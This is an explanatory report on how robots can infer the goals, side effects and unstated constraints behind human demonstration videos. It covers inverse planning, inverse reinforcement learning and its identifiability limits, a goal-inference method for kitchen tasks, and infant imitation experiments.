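# Learning what people want physical tasks to achieve from watching them act

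## What a robot has to work out from a video of a person

Learning from human video is a branch of robotics in which engineers train robots on recordings of people doing physical tasks such as cooking, folding laundry or stocking shelves. The recordings come from the internet, fixed cameras in laboratories and, increasingly, cameras that people wear while they work. These demonstration videos show hands and objects moving, but they contain no commands that a robot could replay and no statement of what the person was trying to achieve. To get a robot to do the same job, engineers have to infer both from the video.

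Copying the movement alone seldom works, because the robot is rarely in the room where the video was filmed and its body differs from the person's. The mug may be on a different shelf, or the robot's arm may be too short to reach as far as the person did. The robot has to work out what the movement was meant to achieve, and what limits apply to achieving it in a different way.

### A spill beside a laptop

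Suppose a glass of water has tipped over on a kitchen table, a hand's width to the right of an open laptop. A person fetches a cloth, folds it in four, lays it on the edge of the puddle nearest the laptop and draws the water to the right in slow, light strokes. When the table is dry, they carry the dripping cloth back around the table to the sink. At some point, a pen has rolled onto the floor.

A robot could take five different things from the scene:

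- The wanted result is a dry table.
- The manner is the slow, light stroke, which soaks water up and does not splash it about. Result and manner together make up the task objective, meaning the state of the world or the way of acting that the person was trying to bring about.
- The person also respects a constraint: no water reaches the laptop, and the wet cloth never passes over it. Since nobody mentions this, it is an implicit constraint.
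- The wet cloth and the fallen pen are side effects. The person caused them and did not want them.
- Folding the cloth in four is a habit, and a robot can ignore it.

Some misreadings of the video do much more harm than others. A robot that mistakes a side effect for the goal will knock pens off tables. If it copies the person's unnecessary habit of folding the cloth, it wastes a few seconds or gets stuck trying to fold it. If it misses the constraint, it may dry the table but ruin the laptop, and an inspection of the tabletop alone would not catch the failure.

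The video doesn't label any of the five. Someone who wipes the water to the right may seem to be protecting the laptop, but a person who always wipes from left to right would make the same strokes. More videos of the same arrangement would not help distinguish these explanations, but one with the laptop on the other side would. Sometimes no amount of observation can distinguish the possible objectives, which researchers call partial identifiability.

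### Policies, rewards and other terms

Most of this work produces a policy, the rule, usually a neural network, that a robot uses to turn what it observes into actions. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, a survey by Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the standard way to train one. At each moment the robot has camera images *o*, joint and gripper readings *s*, and an instruction *l* such as "wipe up the water". The policy π assigns a probability to every possible short sequence of next actions *a*. Training adjusts the network to maximize the sum of log π(*a* | *o*, *s*, *l*) over a set of recorded robot runs, so that it assigns the highest probability to the recorded actions. This method, called imitation learning, needs the actions *a* for every moment of every recording, and a video of a person doesn't include them.

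A robot can also learn a policy using a reward function, which scores a state or a stretch of behaviour, with higher scores for better behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries different actions, and training shifts its policy towards those that scored higher. A reward function for "dry table, unharmed laptop" would be awkward to write by hand, so engineers often learn one from data, and the result is called a reward model. *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) defines a reward model as a map from a sequence of observations and an instruction to a sequence of scores, one for each moment. A score that estimates how far the task has advanced is called a progress score, and might run from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. Engineers use the scores to train a policy or to pick the best of several actions that a trained policy proposes, so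 scoring errors can cause the robot to act wrongly.

An affordance is a way an object can be acted on. Robotics researchers usually represent it as a prediction of where to touch the object and how it will then move, for example that a cloth lifts from a corner or a laptop's lid swings on its hinge. In *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, a survey of what robots can learn from first-person video, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that affordances from human demonstrations cover the uses people happened to make of an object, not all valid actions. A grip that suits fingers also may not suit a robot's hand.

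This report refers throughout to two kinds of large model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text, so an engineer can show it the spill video and ask what the person is doing. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a VLM. It takes images and an instruction and outputs actions.

The embodiment gap is the set of differences in body, viewpoint and strength between the person in the video and the robot. Hands and grippers, for example, differ in how they bend and how they touch things. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add in *EgoRecovery* that the person and the robot differ in control frequency, the rate at which new movement commands arrive.

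### What the camera misses

A camera does not record force, so a robot has to guess how hard a person pressed on a cloth, and success at some tasks depends on that guess. Wang and colleagues point out that a robot can follow a motion well within its joint limits and still lose its grip, because the video does not show friction. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) describes a system that converts videos of people into training data for robots. Even with stereo video, the system cannot yet label tasks that depend on force or fine precision, such as tight insertion, accurately enough. It can slow a human motion down to the robot's pace, but it cannot repair a reach too long for the robot's arm or a grasp its hand cannot form.

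A robot also has to work out what is outside the frame or hidden behind something else. Fingers hide the object they hold, and hands drift out of view. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that developers now request footage from the wrist, since a camera on the head can miss the moment when a hand touches an object. The video also leaves out whatever happened before the recording began. If the laptop was already broken, for example, the person may not have been protecting it.

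For inferring goals, the most awkward omission from a video is the actions the person considered and rejected. The person may have thought of moving the laptop first, or of reaching for paper towels, and decided against it. Those decisions would reveal a good deal about what the person cared about, but an engineer can only reconstruct them by asking what else the person could have done and why what they did might have looked better.

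Failures are also rare in the footage. People are good at their own chores, and *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) notes that human video demonstrations consist mainly of successes. As a result, according to the paper, a reward method that measures value by distance in time may have trouble telling a real success from a failure. Researchers also have a reason to prefer footage of successes, because methods that train humanoid robots to imitate a video need a successful demonstration to copy, according to *Track-and-Complete* (2026).

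Recordings made on robots also mostly show successes. Tian and colleagues give several reasons: failures take time and can damage hardware; imitation learning calls for expert examples, so dataset builders filter out the bad ones; and the failures that remain are seldom released. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* describes Fernando Flores, who steers robot arms through pouring coffee for the San Francisco startup Encord. He still often spills, and when he does, he deletes the recording, so a robot that learns from his data will be shown many clean pours and hardly any spills.

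Ge and colleagues had people deliberately set up states in which a task had already gone wrong, such as sweeping a table or stacking cubes, and then record the short correction. Counting time for set-up, resets and discarded attempts, people produced about ten times as many usable recoveries per hour as operators steering a robot. That ratio was measured under one protocol and might not hold for longer tasks. The team still needed recoveries recorded on the robot, 50 for each task alongside 300 from people, to connect the human corrections to robot commands. A video of someone realigning a toppled stack also shows only how to correct that failure, not which outcomes the person would have counted as failures.

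### Why engineers use video anyway

The main alternative to video is teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task while a computer records the robot's state and camera images. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that these data are appealing because they match what the robot can physically do. But collecting them is slow, and each hour of data occupies a robot and an operator. The operator often cannot feel the object, which makes delicate work clumsy, and Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of the recordings prove useful for training. Flores can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, and Encord charges clients up to $1,000 for an hour of data.

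Language models can be trained on the large supply of text on the internet. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of it, but as Potter observes, no comparable public stock of robot data exists.

People do chores all day, and cameras are cheap. Figure, a company that builds humanoid robots, runs an app through which it pays people to film themselves at home and at work. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports more than 16 million uploaded videos and $15 million in payments, or a little under a dollar a video. Memories.ai, a startup that sells first-person footage to robot developers, told Shao that its network had recorded over 1 million hours in the first month of a trial. DoorDash pays some of its delivery couriers to film themselves loading dishwashers and folding clothes, according to Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash's New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot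 Trainers* (2026). *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes similar work there.

These are the companies' own counts of the footage they collected, and they don't measure how much of it taught a robot something. Figure screens its uploads for quality, fraud and near-duplicates before use. By the company's count, every 1,000 hours include 373 different tasks, 1,146 different objects and 116 different environments. A laboratory with a few robot arms would struggle to match that variety. Still, few in the field expect video alone to be enough to train robots. Rick Zhuang of Nvidia, which works with Memories.ai, told Shao that human video is most useful alongside robot demonstrations and simulation.

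### The order of the work, and how to judge it

To get from video of a person to a working robot, an engineer has to solve a series of problems, each of which depends on the ones before it. The first is to identify the person's goal, which means asking how far behaviour can show what the goal is, then separating the intended result from its side effects. The engineer then works out where people take hold of objects and how the objects move. After that, the engineer can either turn the video into a reward or train a policy on it directly. Constraints need separate work because people reveal them mostly by what they don't do. Finally, the engineer tests whether a learned reward agrees with human judgement, what a robot does when trained to maximise that reward, and whether a robot given good examples has still learned the wrong goal.

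The first of three recurring questions is whether the robot found the right goal. At the kitchen table, a robot that found it would try to dry the table, not just move a cloth about or put a pen on the floor.

A robot can do well on the goal while breaking the constraints, and an automatic score may not reveal the difference. Tian and colleagues filmed a robot that had been told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without colliding with a bowl. The robot lifted the lid and moved it towards the table, but knocked it into the bowl. All three reward models they tested gave the attempt high scores. The instruction stated the constraint in that case, whereas in the kitchen table example nobody mentions the laptop.

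What the robot learns also has to hold in scenes that differ from the video. If the laptop is moved to the right of the puddle, a robot that learned "draw the water to the right" will competently sweep the water into the keyboard. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A test can't detect it if the scene stays close to the training examples, so it matters how much the test scenes differ from them. Ge and colleagues, for instance, say they started their robots from failures of the same pattern as the training tasks. Their success rates therefore apply to related failures and don't show how the robots would handle unfamiliar ones.

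## How far observed behaviour determines the objective behind it

A person who carries a mug past an empty shelf to a farther one probably has a reason. The extra walk is evidence of what they want, because someone happy with either shelf would be unlikely to make it. Inverse planning turns this reasoning into a calculation. An engineer lists the goals the person might have had, works out how efficient the filmed behaviour would have been for each, and favours the goals for which it would have been efficient.

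### From a choice to a goal

The calculation needs a rule for how people choose. Most researchers use noisy rationality, which they also call Boltzmann rationality:

P(behaviour | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

- P(behaviour | goal) is the probability that a person with this goal would act in this way.
- Cost is what it takes to reach the goal by acting in this way, in effort, time or anything else the person would rather save. Behaviour that misses the goal has an unlimited cost.
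- β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the cheaper option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always take the cheapest.
- The exponential function, exp, makes every extra unit of cost divide the probability by the same factor, about 7.4 when β is 2.
- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get an actual probability, the engineer divides by the sum of the same expression over everything the person could have done.

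By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after watching the video (the posterior) is proportional to P(behaviour | goal) times the probability the engineer gave that goal beforehand (the prior).

Suppose reaching the near shelf takes 1 unit of effort, reaching the far shelf takes 2, both have room, and β is 2. Someone who wants the mug on any shelf picks the far one with probability exp(−4) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)), or 0.12. Someone who specifically wants it on the far shelf goes there with a probability of about 1. If the two goals started out equally likely, seeing the person choose the far shelf gives the far-shelf goal a posterior probability of 1 / (1 + 0.12), or 0.89.

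If the near shelf was full, people with either goal would have used the far shelf, so the video gives no evidence either way and the posterior stays at 0.5. The person's movements are the same whether the near shelf was full or had room, so a robot that can't see the space on that shelf can't tell which posterior is correct.

The posterior also depends on β and the prior, which the video doesn't provide. If β is 0.5, which describes a rather careless person, the posterior is only 0.73. If β returns to 2 but the prior for the far-shelf goal is 0.1, the posterior is 0.48.

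### How people infer goals

People also seem to reason in roughly this way. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told the participants that the dot was an alien heading for one of three marked places, and that it could pass through walls only where there were gaps. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the destination.

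In some of the mazes, two of the places lay behind a wall, and the shortest routes to them were the same until the dot had passed the wall. Up to that point, people rated the two places about equally likely to be the dot's goal. After a single step towards one of them, people concluded that it was the goal, as the formula predicts.

The team compared several accounts of what people assume about goals. One allowed a single fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change along the way, a third allowed a stop en route, and a simple rule of thumb used only the latest move. The account with changing goals fitted best. In the team's plotted example, β is 2 and there is a 25% chance of a new goal after every step. This matters for household video, where people often break off one job to start another. If the engineer's model allows only one fixed goal, it can explain a detour only as carelessness.

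Goals were much easier to infer in this experiment than they would be in a kitchen. The participants saw the whole maze from above and knew all three possible destinations in advance, and the models assumed that the alien knew the layout too. A person in a kitchen, by contrast, may go to the far shelf because they wrongly believe the near one is full.

### From a list of goals to a reward function

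Much of what people want at home is hard to express as a list of destinations, because they weigh several things at once, such as speed against the risk of a spill. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore infers a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as finding a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and began by describing every reward for which a given policy is optimal.

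*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition a reward must meet for the observed policy to be optimal. When the reward depends only on the current state, the action the policy picks in every state must lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. Even a reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every state is then worth the same. In the mug example, a perfectly rational person's trip shows only that the far shelf is worth at least one unit more to them than the near one, and it sets no upper limit on the difference.

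Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a principled way to handle this ambiguity. They describe each path by features *f*, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum θ·*f*, where θ holds the unknown weights. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the average features of the demonstrations. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, so that it adds no preference that the data don't call for. The result is

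P(path | θ) = exp(θ·*f*) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·*f*) over all paths. This is the noisy-rationality formula again, with β × cost replaced by minus the reward.

The team fitted the weights to 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403, giving the model each trip's start and end. Its most likely route overlapped with the driver's real one for 79% of the distance on average, against 72% for a model that chose the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips, against 43% for the fastest-route model. The weights therefore helped predict driving in the same city, though the test doesn't show that they reflected what the drivers cared about.

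A learner may not need to identify the true reward weights to imitate an expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner whose average features match the expert's performs as well as the expert, whatever the true weights, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. This condition is a serious limitation for a household robot. If the features omit the distance from the wet cloth to the laptop, the robot can match every average and still drip on the keyboard.

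Later work extended the method to settings where actions have random outcomes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called that extension the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data. They found that whole families of rewards produce identical behaviour, even assuming that the observer knows how the world responds to actions and that the model of how people choose is exactly right.

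One such family comes from potential shaping, which adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*. Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Along any path, the added terms cancel except for the value of Φ at the start, which is the same whatever the person does next. Every plan from that start therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the best plan remains the best.

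Suppose a mug is on a table, the true reward for getting it to a shelf is 1, and γ = 0.9. The person can move the mug to the shelf in one step or set it down on a counter first. Let Φ be 5 for the counter and 0 for the table and the shelf.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Table to counter | 0 | 4.5 |
| Each further step left on the counter | 0 | −0.5 |
| Counter to shelf | 1 | −4 |
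| Table straight to shelf | 1 | 1 |
| **Discounted total:** by way of the counter | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Discounted total:** left on the counter for good | 0 | 0 |

A robot that plans with the shaped reward at the same discount factor will take the mug straight to the shelf. But anyone who reads that reward as a description of what the person wants will conclude that the person loves putting mugs on counters and hates moving them from there to shelves.

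Ambiguity like this is harmless as long as every reward that fits the data leads to the same action. Skalse and colleagues formalise this by counting a source of data as good enough for a use if any two rewards that fit the data equally well give the same result in that use. The mug example passes this test while the far shelf has space, because putting the next mug there satisfies both "any shelf" and "the far shelf" and wastes at most a little effort. Once the far shelf is full, the robot should use the near shelf if the goal is "any shelf", but make room on the far one if the goal is "the far shelf".

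An expert who never makes a mistake is one of the least informative people to watch, because their choices show which option is best but not by how much. People who choose noisily make small mistakes more often than large ones, so their error rates over many observations reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy-rational behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of the same action.

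### What happens when the world changes

The other change is more harmful. Suppose a quick wipe dries the table nine times in ten and splashes the laptop the tenth time. The true reward is 1 for a dry table and −10 for a splash, so a quick wipe is worth −0.1 on average. A reward of −1 for drying the table and 8 for a splash gives the same average. A learner that infers the reward only from people's choices between wipes can't tell the two apart, although the second rewards splashing the laptop.

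If the job passes to a robot whose quick wipe splashes half the time, the true value of the wipe falls to −4.5, but its value under the wrong reward rises to 3.5, so a robot following that reward will use it. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new setting, then for any value at all, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value. The proof needs rewards that can depend on an action's outcome, so this freedom disappears if the engineer requires the reward to depend only on the current state, or on the state and the action.

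Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the possible error on a scale where 1 is the largest distance between two rewards. After any change in how the world responds to actions, however small, two rewards that fit the old behaviour can be 1 apart. The same holds for a change in the discount factor, γ. For example, when γ is 0.5, the shaped reward in the table makes leaving the mug on the counter permanently worth 4 and taking it to the shelf worth 1.

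These theorems cover the worst case. They show that some bad reward fits the data, but an IRL method may well select a better one, especially if the engineer restricts it to simple rewards. Still, robots that learn from human video can't avoid the theorems' conditions. A gripper slips on objects that fingers would hold, so the robot's actions have different outcomes from the person's even in the same kitchen.

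### When people don't choose as the model assumes

The results so far assume that the model of how people choose is correct, which it never quite is. Skalse and Abate also studied which errors in that model are safe. An engineer who assumes noisy rationality will still find the right optimal policy if the person departs from the formula, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. Ranking all policies correctly is harder, and the only safe error in that case is a wrong value of β. If the engineer assumes that people choose perfectly, no error in the assumption is safe.

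An incorrect model of the setting can be just as harmful. In the full-shelf example, if the engineer believes the near shelf had room when it didn't, the calculation returns 0.89 instead of the correct 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny mistake about how the world responds to actions can produce a large error in the learned reward. They show that a small error in estimating the person's behaviour can have the same effect, although their proof uses rewards close to zero, which describe someone with almost no preferences. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors, and the errors shrank as the models improved.

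More footage can strengthen a wrong inference. Suppose someone keeps using the far shelf out of habit, though they would be just as happy with the near one. If the engineer treats each trip as an independent choice, the posterior probability that the far shelf is the goal rises from 0.89 after one video to 0.986 after two and 0.998 after three. The robot becomes nearly certain of a false goal because noisy rationality models mistakes as random, while a habit produces the same mistake each time.

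Impatience produces another systematic error. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kt*) of its full value, where *k* sets how impatient the person is. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who discount this way.

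In the paper's gym example, buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. With *k* = 1, the plan looks worthwhile from home, at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Someone who watches this and assumes exponential discounting may conclude that the person likes buying memberships for their own sake. The same can happen in a kitchen, when a person takes out vegetables for dinner and then orders a pizza. The paper proves that if people discount in any way other than exponentially, IRL can't recover enough about the reward to identify the right optimal policy.

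### Can simplicity separate goals from mistakes?

One response is to learn the person's way of choosing and their goal together, and let simplicity pick between the explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails. They split behaviour into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's skill and bias. For any behaviour and any reward whatsoever, some planner connects the two. The trip to the far shelf fits all of these people:

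- someone who wants the mug on the far shelf and plans well
- someone who wants it anywhere but the far shelf and plans so badly that they always do the opposite of what they want
- someone who wants nothing and goes to the far shelf as a fixed routine
- someone whose only wish is to make exactly the movements they make

Watching more behaviour can't eliminate any of the rewards that fit the behaviour already observed. If the robot maximises one of them just because it fits, the resulting loss could be at least half as bad as the worst possible loss.

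Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. On that measure, the bizarre hypothesis that a person always does the opposite of what they want is almost as simple as the hypothesis that they act sensibly, because its program needs only two more minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. The hypotheses that the person is just following a routine, or wants to make those exact movements, are also simple, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the explanation people would recognise as reasonable is longer, because it has to specify which of a person's many actions are mistakes.

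That last step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable account of someone's goals and biases is complicated, but so is their behaviour, and the account might still be the shortest way to generate it. In that case any program for the fixed routine would have to contain the reasonable account and would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann can reply that nobody has found a simple route from behaviour to a list of mistakes despite centuries of trying, which is evidence for the conjecture but not proof. Even if the conjecture is false, the program for a person who does the opposite of what they want is still about as short as the program for the sensible person.

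A more practical reply is that engineers never rely on simplicity alone. In the noisy-rationality formula, flipping the signs of both β and the costs leaves every probability unchanged, so engineers rule out the reversed costs by requiring β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, and they call this kind of commitment a normative assumption. They observe that people must share many such assumptions, since we often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. They conclude that these assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour.

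It is still unclear how few assumptions about how people plan are enough to infer their objectives from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann thought a promising approach was to start with a noisy-rational planner and let it adapt to a person's systematic errors. Shah and colleagues tested learned planners in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

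### What narrows the possibilities

Varied scenes help when the candidate goals predict different actions in them, as they would at the kitchen table with the laptop on the other side of the puddle. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a formal result by Amin and Singh that an observer who sees optimal behaviour under every possible way the world could respond to actions can determine the reward up to its scale and a constant, neither of which affects what is best. Filming every possible world is impossible, but Cao and colleagues showed that combining just several environments also reduces the ambiguity. A dataset's value for inferring goals therefore depends less on how many environments it contains than on how many of them would make people with different goals act differently. Amin and Singh's result also assumes optimal behaviour, so new scenes don't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

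Comparisons add information that demonstrations lack. In a comparison, an engineer shows someone two clips and asks which is better. Under the usual model, the chance of choosing clip A over clip B depends on the difference in their total rewards, through the same exponential formula. If β is 2 and people prefer A 88% of the time, A's total reward is about one unit higher than B's.

Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward completely, except for events that can't happen. Comparing only whole runs from start to finish leaves some potential shaping undetermined. Short clips narrow down the reward further because they show individual steps. The shaped reward listed in the table ranks moving the mug from table to counter above moving it from counter to shelf, and anyone who sees the two clips can say that this is wrong. Clips can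 also show failures that people rarely film, such as a wet cloth passing over a laptop.

These guarantees depend on people making mistakes. If someone always picks the better clip, their choices show which outcomes they prefer but not by how much. The robot may learn that a dry table is better than a damp one and that a damp table is better than a soaked laptop, but not whether a faster wipe is worth a 1% risk to the laptop. The theorem also assumes that errors follow the exponential formula exactly, and real raters' errors won't.

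An engineer can instead ask the person about risks directly, such as whether they would rather have a damp table for certain or a dry one with a 1% chance of a soaked laptop. Skalse and colleagues show that, even if the person makes no errors, consistent answers to all such questions determine the reward except for its scale, a limited form of potential shaping, and the rewards for events that can't be reached.

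Asking a person directly about their goal can also change the robot's estimate a lot. In the mug example, suppose people answer truthfully 95% of the time. If the near shelf was full, so that the posterior stayed at 0.5, asking "Would the near shelf have been fine?" moves it to 0.05 or 0.95. If the near shelf had room and the robot's probability for the far-shelf goal was 0.89, a "yes" lowers it to 0.31.

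The 95% is itself a normative assumption, and people's answers are less stable than it implies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of the questions changed what people reported about their own values, and another in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Answering questions also takes the person's time, and many aren't worth asking. While the far shelf has room, the robot can put the mug there and satisfy either goal, so it doesn't need to ask until the shelf is full.

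## Telling the intended result from its side effects

*Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) describes a person in a mock-up kitchen who moves a box of crackers into the storage area and then moves a bowl onto the stove. The person may have moved the box only because it was between the bowl and the stove, in which case its arrival in storage was a side effect. A robot that took both results as the task would put the crackers away whenever it used the stove.

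Neither the last frame nor the list of actions shows which result the person intended, because on either explanation the person moves the box, then the bowl, and leaves both in the same places. Huang and colleagues looked for the difference in the path the box took. Their work predates general-purpose VLMs, but it applies inverse planning to real video, and every step of the reasoning can be inspected.

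### Was the box in the way?

The method has four steps:

1. Split the video. Software tracks the position and orientation of every object and starts a new segment when a different object begins to move, so each segment contains one object's journey.
2. List what each move achieved. The software compares the start and end of the segment and notes which facts became true, such as "the crackers are in storage". It also checks whether the move opened a path that another object needed later.
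3. Compare the path the object took with the best path for each explanation.
4. Drop results that only prepared later ones. If someone puts a bowl on the stove, cooks what is in it and moves the bowl back to the table, "bowl on the stove" was a means to cooking and comes off the list.

The third step matters only when a move did two things at once. If the move made a new fact true and opened no path, the method counts the fact as intended. If it opened a path and made no new fact true, the person was clearing the way. The crackers are the hard case, because moving them did both. Here the method uses the noisy-rationality formula, with wasted effort as the cost:

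P(path | purpose) ∝ exp(−(*taken* + *remaining* − *shortest*))

- *Taken* is the cost of the path the box really followed.
- *Remaining* is the cheapest way to achieve the purpose from where the box ended up. It is zero if the move already achieved it.
- *Shortest* is the cheapest way to achieve the purpose from where the box started.

For the purpose "in storage", the shortest path runs to the nearest part of the storage area. For "out of the way", the software works out the region the bowl later passed through, then searches for the shortest path that moves the box out of that region.

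Suppose the person moved the box of crackers 5 units. Storing it required moving it at least 4 units, but 1 unit would have been enough to let the bowl past. Someone who wanted the crackers stored would have wasted 1 unit of effort, while someone who only wanted them out of the way would have wasted 4. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the goal was storage is 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or 0.95. If the two required distances were swapped, the probability that the goal was to clear the way would be 0.95.

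When a move achieves both purposes, the method favours the one that needed the longer trip. This is usually sensible, since few people carry a box four times as far as they have to. But it gets the purpose wrong when someone puts the crackers in storage only to clear a crowded counter. The formula also picks a single purpose, although a tidy cook might want both.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 24 cooking tasks. Each task required the person to pour an ingredient into a bowl and cook it, with a cracker box, sugar box or mustard bottle blocking one of those steps. In half the tasks, the goal included moving that object to a new region, and in the other half it was just an obstacle. They recorded four demonstrations of each task, making 96 videos, and left out those in which the tracking had failed badly. They counted a result as a success only if the inferred list of goals matched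 the real one exactly.

The method succeeded on 47% of the test videos. The best alternative, a statistical model of which goals go with which start and end states, succeeded on 26%. A rule that counted every achieved fact as a goal, except those that prepared later ones, succeeded on 24%, and a neural network trained on the object tracks succeeded on 17%. The statistical model and the neural network had fewer than 50 videos to train on, so they might do better with more.

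Inferring the goal from the last frame alone never produced an exact match. It found 98% of the real goals, but only 31% of the facts it listed were goals, even in a tabletop kitchen with a handful of objects. Most of the method's advantage comes from the comparison with the "out of the way" explanation. When the team removed that explanation and checked only how efficiently each object had reached its new region, success fell to 29%.

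The system gets the whole goal right less than half the time, so it is not reliable enough to use unsupervised in a kitchen. Huang and colleagues connected it to a robot arm in a real kitchen and show it cooking spam after watching a person do so. The person had moved a sugar box aside, but the robot left its own sugar box in place because the box wasn't blocking anything. This example shows what a robot can do when the system infers the correct goal, but the team gives no success rate for the robot.

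The method of Huang and colleagues also assumes that demonstrators move legibly, meaning that they try to make their purpose clear to a viewer. That is reasonable for someone acting out an assigned task for a camera, but a person clearing up after dinner has no viewer in mind and may shove the crackers wherever there is a gap. Most of the footage that companies now collect is closer to the second case.

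The method is also limited to inferring goals from the list of possible facts, which engineers write in advance. In the example of water spilled on the kitchen table, it could distinguish "table dry" from "pen on the floor" only if both were listed.

### What infants make of a failed attempt

Huang and colleagues' method chooses among results the person achieved. If someone drops the bowl on the way to the stove, "bowl on the stove" never becomes true, so the method can't identify it as the intended result. Children can infer the intended result from a failed attempt like this before they are two.

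Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys he had built himself, so the children could not have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that could be pulled apart, and another was a box with a button to press with a stick. Ten children watched an adult complete the action with each toy. Another ten watched the adult try three times and fail. For example, his hand slipped off the dumbbell, or the stick came down beside the button. The adult gave no sign of failure in his face or words. Each child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

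Children who had seen only failures performed the intended action in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who had seen it done properly. In the control groups, the rate was 24% for children who saw no demonstration and 20% for those who saw the adult handle the toys without attempting anything. The children who had seen failures did not find the action by trial and error, since they took about five seconds on average, not significantly longer than the roughly four seconds taken by those who had seen it succeed.

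To test whether the children could have worked out the goal from the movement alone, Meltzoff built mechanical pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled outward and slipped off just as the adult's fingers had. In a new group of 60 children, 60% of those who watched a person fail then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine. The two movements were nearly the same, so the children must have used something besides the movement to infer the goal. Meltzoff's explanation is that they understand people, but not machines, as having goals. In the terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the children brought that assumption to the behaviour and could not have inferred it from the behaviour alone.

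Infants may also consider why a person acted oddly. Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported in 2002 that 14-month-olds who watched a woman switch on a lamp with her forehead often copied her if her hands were free, but far fewer did if she was using her hands to hold a blanket around herself. The researchers proposed that infants judge whether an action was a rational choice. On this account, infants infer that a woman with free hands must have had some reason to use her head, while one with full hands had no alternative, so using her head was not part of what she wanted. The cracker-box example involves the same inference, with a blocked path as the constraint instead of a blanket.

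Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment and got the same pattern. Ten of 14 infants copied the woman's forehead action when her hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when her hands were full. But they suspected that the strange sight of a woman wrapped to the neck in a blanket had distracted the infants from what she did with her forehead.

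They therefore added two conditions. In the first, the woman wore the blanket through the whole five-minute warm-up, so the infants got used to it before she touched the lamp. Her hands were as full as before, yet 11 of 15 infants copied her. In the second, her hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table as a distraction. Eight of 15 copied her, a rate between those of the two original conditions and not significantly different from either.

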